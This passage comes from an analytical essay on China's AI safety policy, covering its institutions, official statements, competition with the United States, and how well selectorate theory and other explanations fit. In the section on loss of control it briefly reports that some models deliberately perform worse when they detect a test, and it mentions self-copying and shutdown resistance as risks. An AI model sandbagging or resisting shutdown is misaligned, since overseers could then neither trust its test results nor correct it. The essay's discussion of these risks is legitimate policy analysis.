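China's counterpart to that institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a few Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Their concerns were taken more seriously in China when prominent figures in Chinese AI joined the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction. Rural pensions began in much the same way.

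Support for AI development is much easier to find. In a 2025 speech, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, but the specific help he promised was for developing it, including tax incentives, government purchases and financing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

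This does not prove that little money goes to safety, because universities and companies can pay for it from their general budgets. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a new safety department in 2026. But Concordia AI's own tests of leading AI models, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, showed in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

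### Human control, regime security and the refusal to slow down

In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, according to Trivium China, a research firm. The firm concluded that he ranked stability above short-term gains from AI.

Two months later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described the risks in more detail in an essay. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that it lists six, including a threat to the security of the political regime. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his claim that hostile forces use AI-generated rumours to threaten China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure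 and proposed a national platform to monitor AI risks. Chen is responsible for the regime's security and can be expected to stress it, so his essay is a poor guide to the whole leadership's priorities. But CAC's own magazine published it, and the political content in TC260's tests fits the same concern.

Beijing has shown no willingness to slow down AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that countries jointly limit the pace of the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering". Beijing had good reason to refuse, since Amodei also wanted democracies to keep the largest possible lead and supported export controls on chips.

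When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The channel grew out of a proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If it works, it will be a real investment, because each government will have to tell a rival about its own failures. China's reluctance to share information about COVID-19 suggests that Beijing may not use the channel promptly.

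Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also test how much Beijing will give up. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove the safeguards from these models and that developers cannot update every copy. Xi nevertheless reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July. Trivium China attributes this to the chance to make other countries rely on Chinese technology, though it also thinks stricter controls on releases are possible.

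The clearest case of restraint came from a company, Z.ai, which in August delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. The model had helped to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Z.ai gave only vetted partners access to its most sensitive abilities. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But the delay only postpones the problem, because Z.ai cannot control how people change the model once its weights are public, as the company conceded, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

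### Which predictions fit

Performance legitimacy and fear of protest both fit the binding rules well. Beijing quickly turned a draft rule into a ban on AI partners for minors and promised to watch for job losses, but it left the risk of losing control of AI to voluntary documents. The ban fits performance legitimacy slightly better, because children who grow attached to a chatbot are unlikely to protest, although their parents might. The promise about job losses fits both explanations.

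The political tests fit basic selectorate theory, which predicts that a leader will protect his own position first. They fit fear of protest equally well, because under either explanation a ruler has reason to stop AI from helping his opponents organise.

Cadre evaluation predicts the form of the rules better than their purpose. TC260's pass marks are typical hard targets. Later in November 2026, a market regulation official announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The count is little indication of whether any of them makes AI safer. But standards bodies everywhere count standards, so the announcement is only modest evidence for an explanation based on how Chinese officials are evaluated.

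The frameworks' warnings about loss of control are harder to explain by public pressure. Few Chinese citizens were demanding protection from self-copying AI in September 2024, and no official could earn promotion by preventing it. Policy communities explain the warnings best, because the scientists behind the warnings had been making the same argument for years. The leadership's own interest in staying in power may have made it receptive. In May 2026 a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders had opened the subject for discussion but had not made up their minds, at least until the latest American models appeared.

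Two explanations remain largely untested. China has not had an AI disaster, so nobody knows whether one would set off a campaign. The closest case came in early 2026, when officials hurriedly issued a series of warnings after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Xi's colleagues could restrain him if he took too many risks with AI. His public position is fairly cautious, but the purges and his third term suggest that this caution depends largely on his own views.

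The planned standards could help distinguish between these explanations. If, before any accident has frightened the public, Beijing requires developers to test internal systems for loss of control and pays inspectors to check, then expert advice or the leader's self-interest will explain the policy better than public opinion does. If the standards instead focus mainly on content, scams and jobs, the visible-harm explanations will look stronger.

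### Competition with the United States

Domestic incentives may matter little if China and the United States are both afraid of falling behind. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue that neither country is ready to slow down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

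Competition makes caution more expensive. Suppose slowing AI development costs a country 1% of GDP a year. If China and its rival both slow down, the yearly chance of a global catastrophe falls from 2% to 1%, but if only China does, it falls to 1.9%. Acting alone, China would pay ten times as much per unit of risk reduction, and it would also fall behind militarily and commercially.

In selectorate theory's fixed-revenue model, leaders with small coalitions cut spending on public goods far more sharply when the price rises than leaders with large ones do. If the price rises from 10 to 100, a leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 cuts this spending from 8% of revenue to 0.7%. A leader with 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of 2,000 cuts it only from 97% to 73%. The theory therefore implies that the United States, where a president needs tens of millions of votes, should be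 much more willing than China to make sacrifices for caution on AI. Yet Trump also rejected a slowdown and said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On this question, rivalry explains both governments' behaviour better than coalition size does.

The refusal to slow down is therefore poor evidence for or against any of the domestic explanations. Beijing's approach to safety research, incident reporting and tests for loss of control is more informative, because these measures would hardly set China back in the race and some would make its products more reliable. Competition cannot easily explain why Beijing requires tests for political content but not tests of whether a model resists shutdown. Technical difficulty might explain it, because researchers still disagree about how to test for shutdown resistance, while anyone can check whether a chatbot answered a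 forbidden question.

### A danger without a Chinese precedent

The Chinese record may also be a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk because every past disaster left a state that could learn from it, as Beijing did after SARS. Campaigns usually follow a crisis, and the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to launch one. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China's centralised authority might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could, The News International reports. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment replied that neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control.

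Officials also lack a shared idea of what they are supposed to prevent. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing on the subject. Without a definition, officials have no target to meet or fake. Even with one, measurement would be difficult, because some models already perform worse on purpose when they detect a test. So a test result, unlike the harvest reports of 1959, could be false even if every official and developer were honest.

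Nuclear power is the most hopeful comparison, since China created a regulator without waiting for an accident. But reactors take years to build and belong to a few state companies, whereas private companies develop most AI models and release new ones every few months, and anyone can copy an open model.

AI could also weaken the motives that led China's rulers to provide public goods. If machines did most of the work, the state would depend less on healthy and educated workers for its taxes, as oil-rich governments do. If machines also did much of the policing, a leader would need fewer loyal officers and have less to fear from crowds. Selectorate theory would then predict fewer public goods from a Chinese leader than it does now, even if AI never escaped human control.
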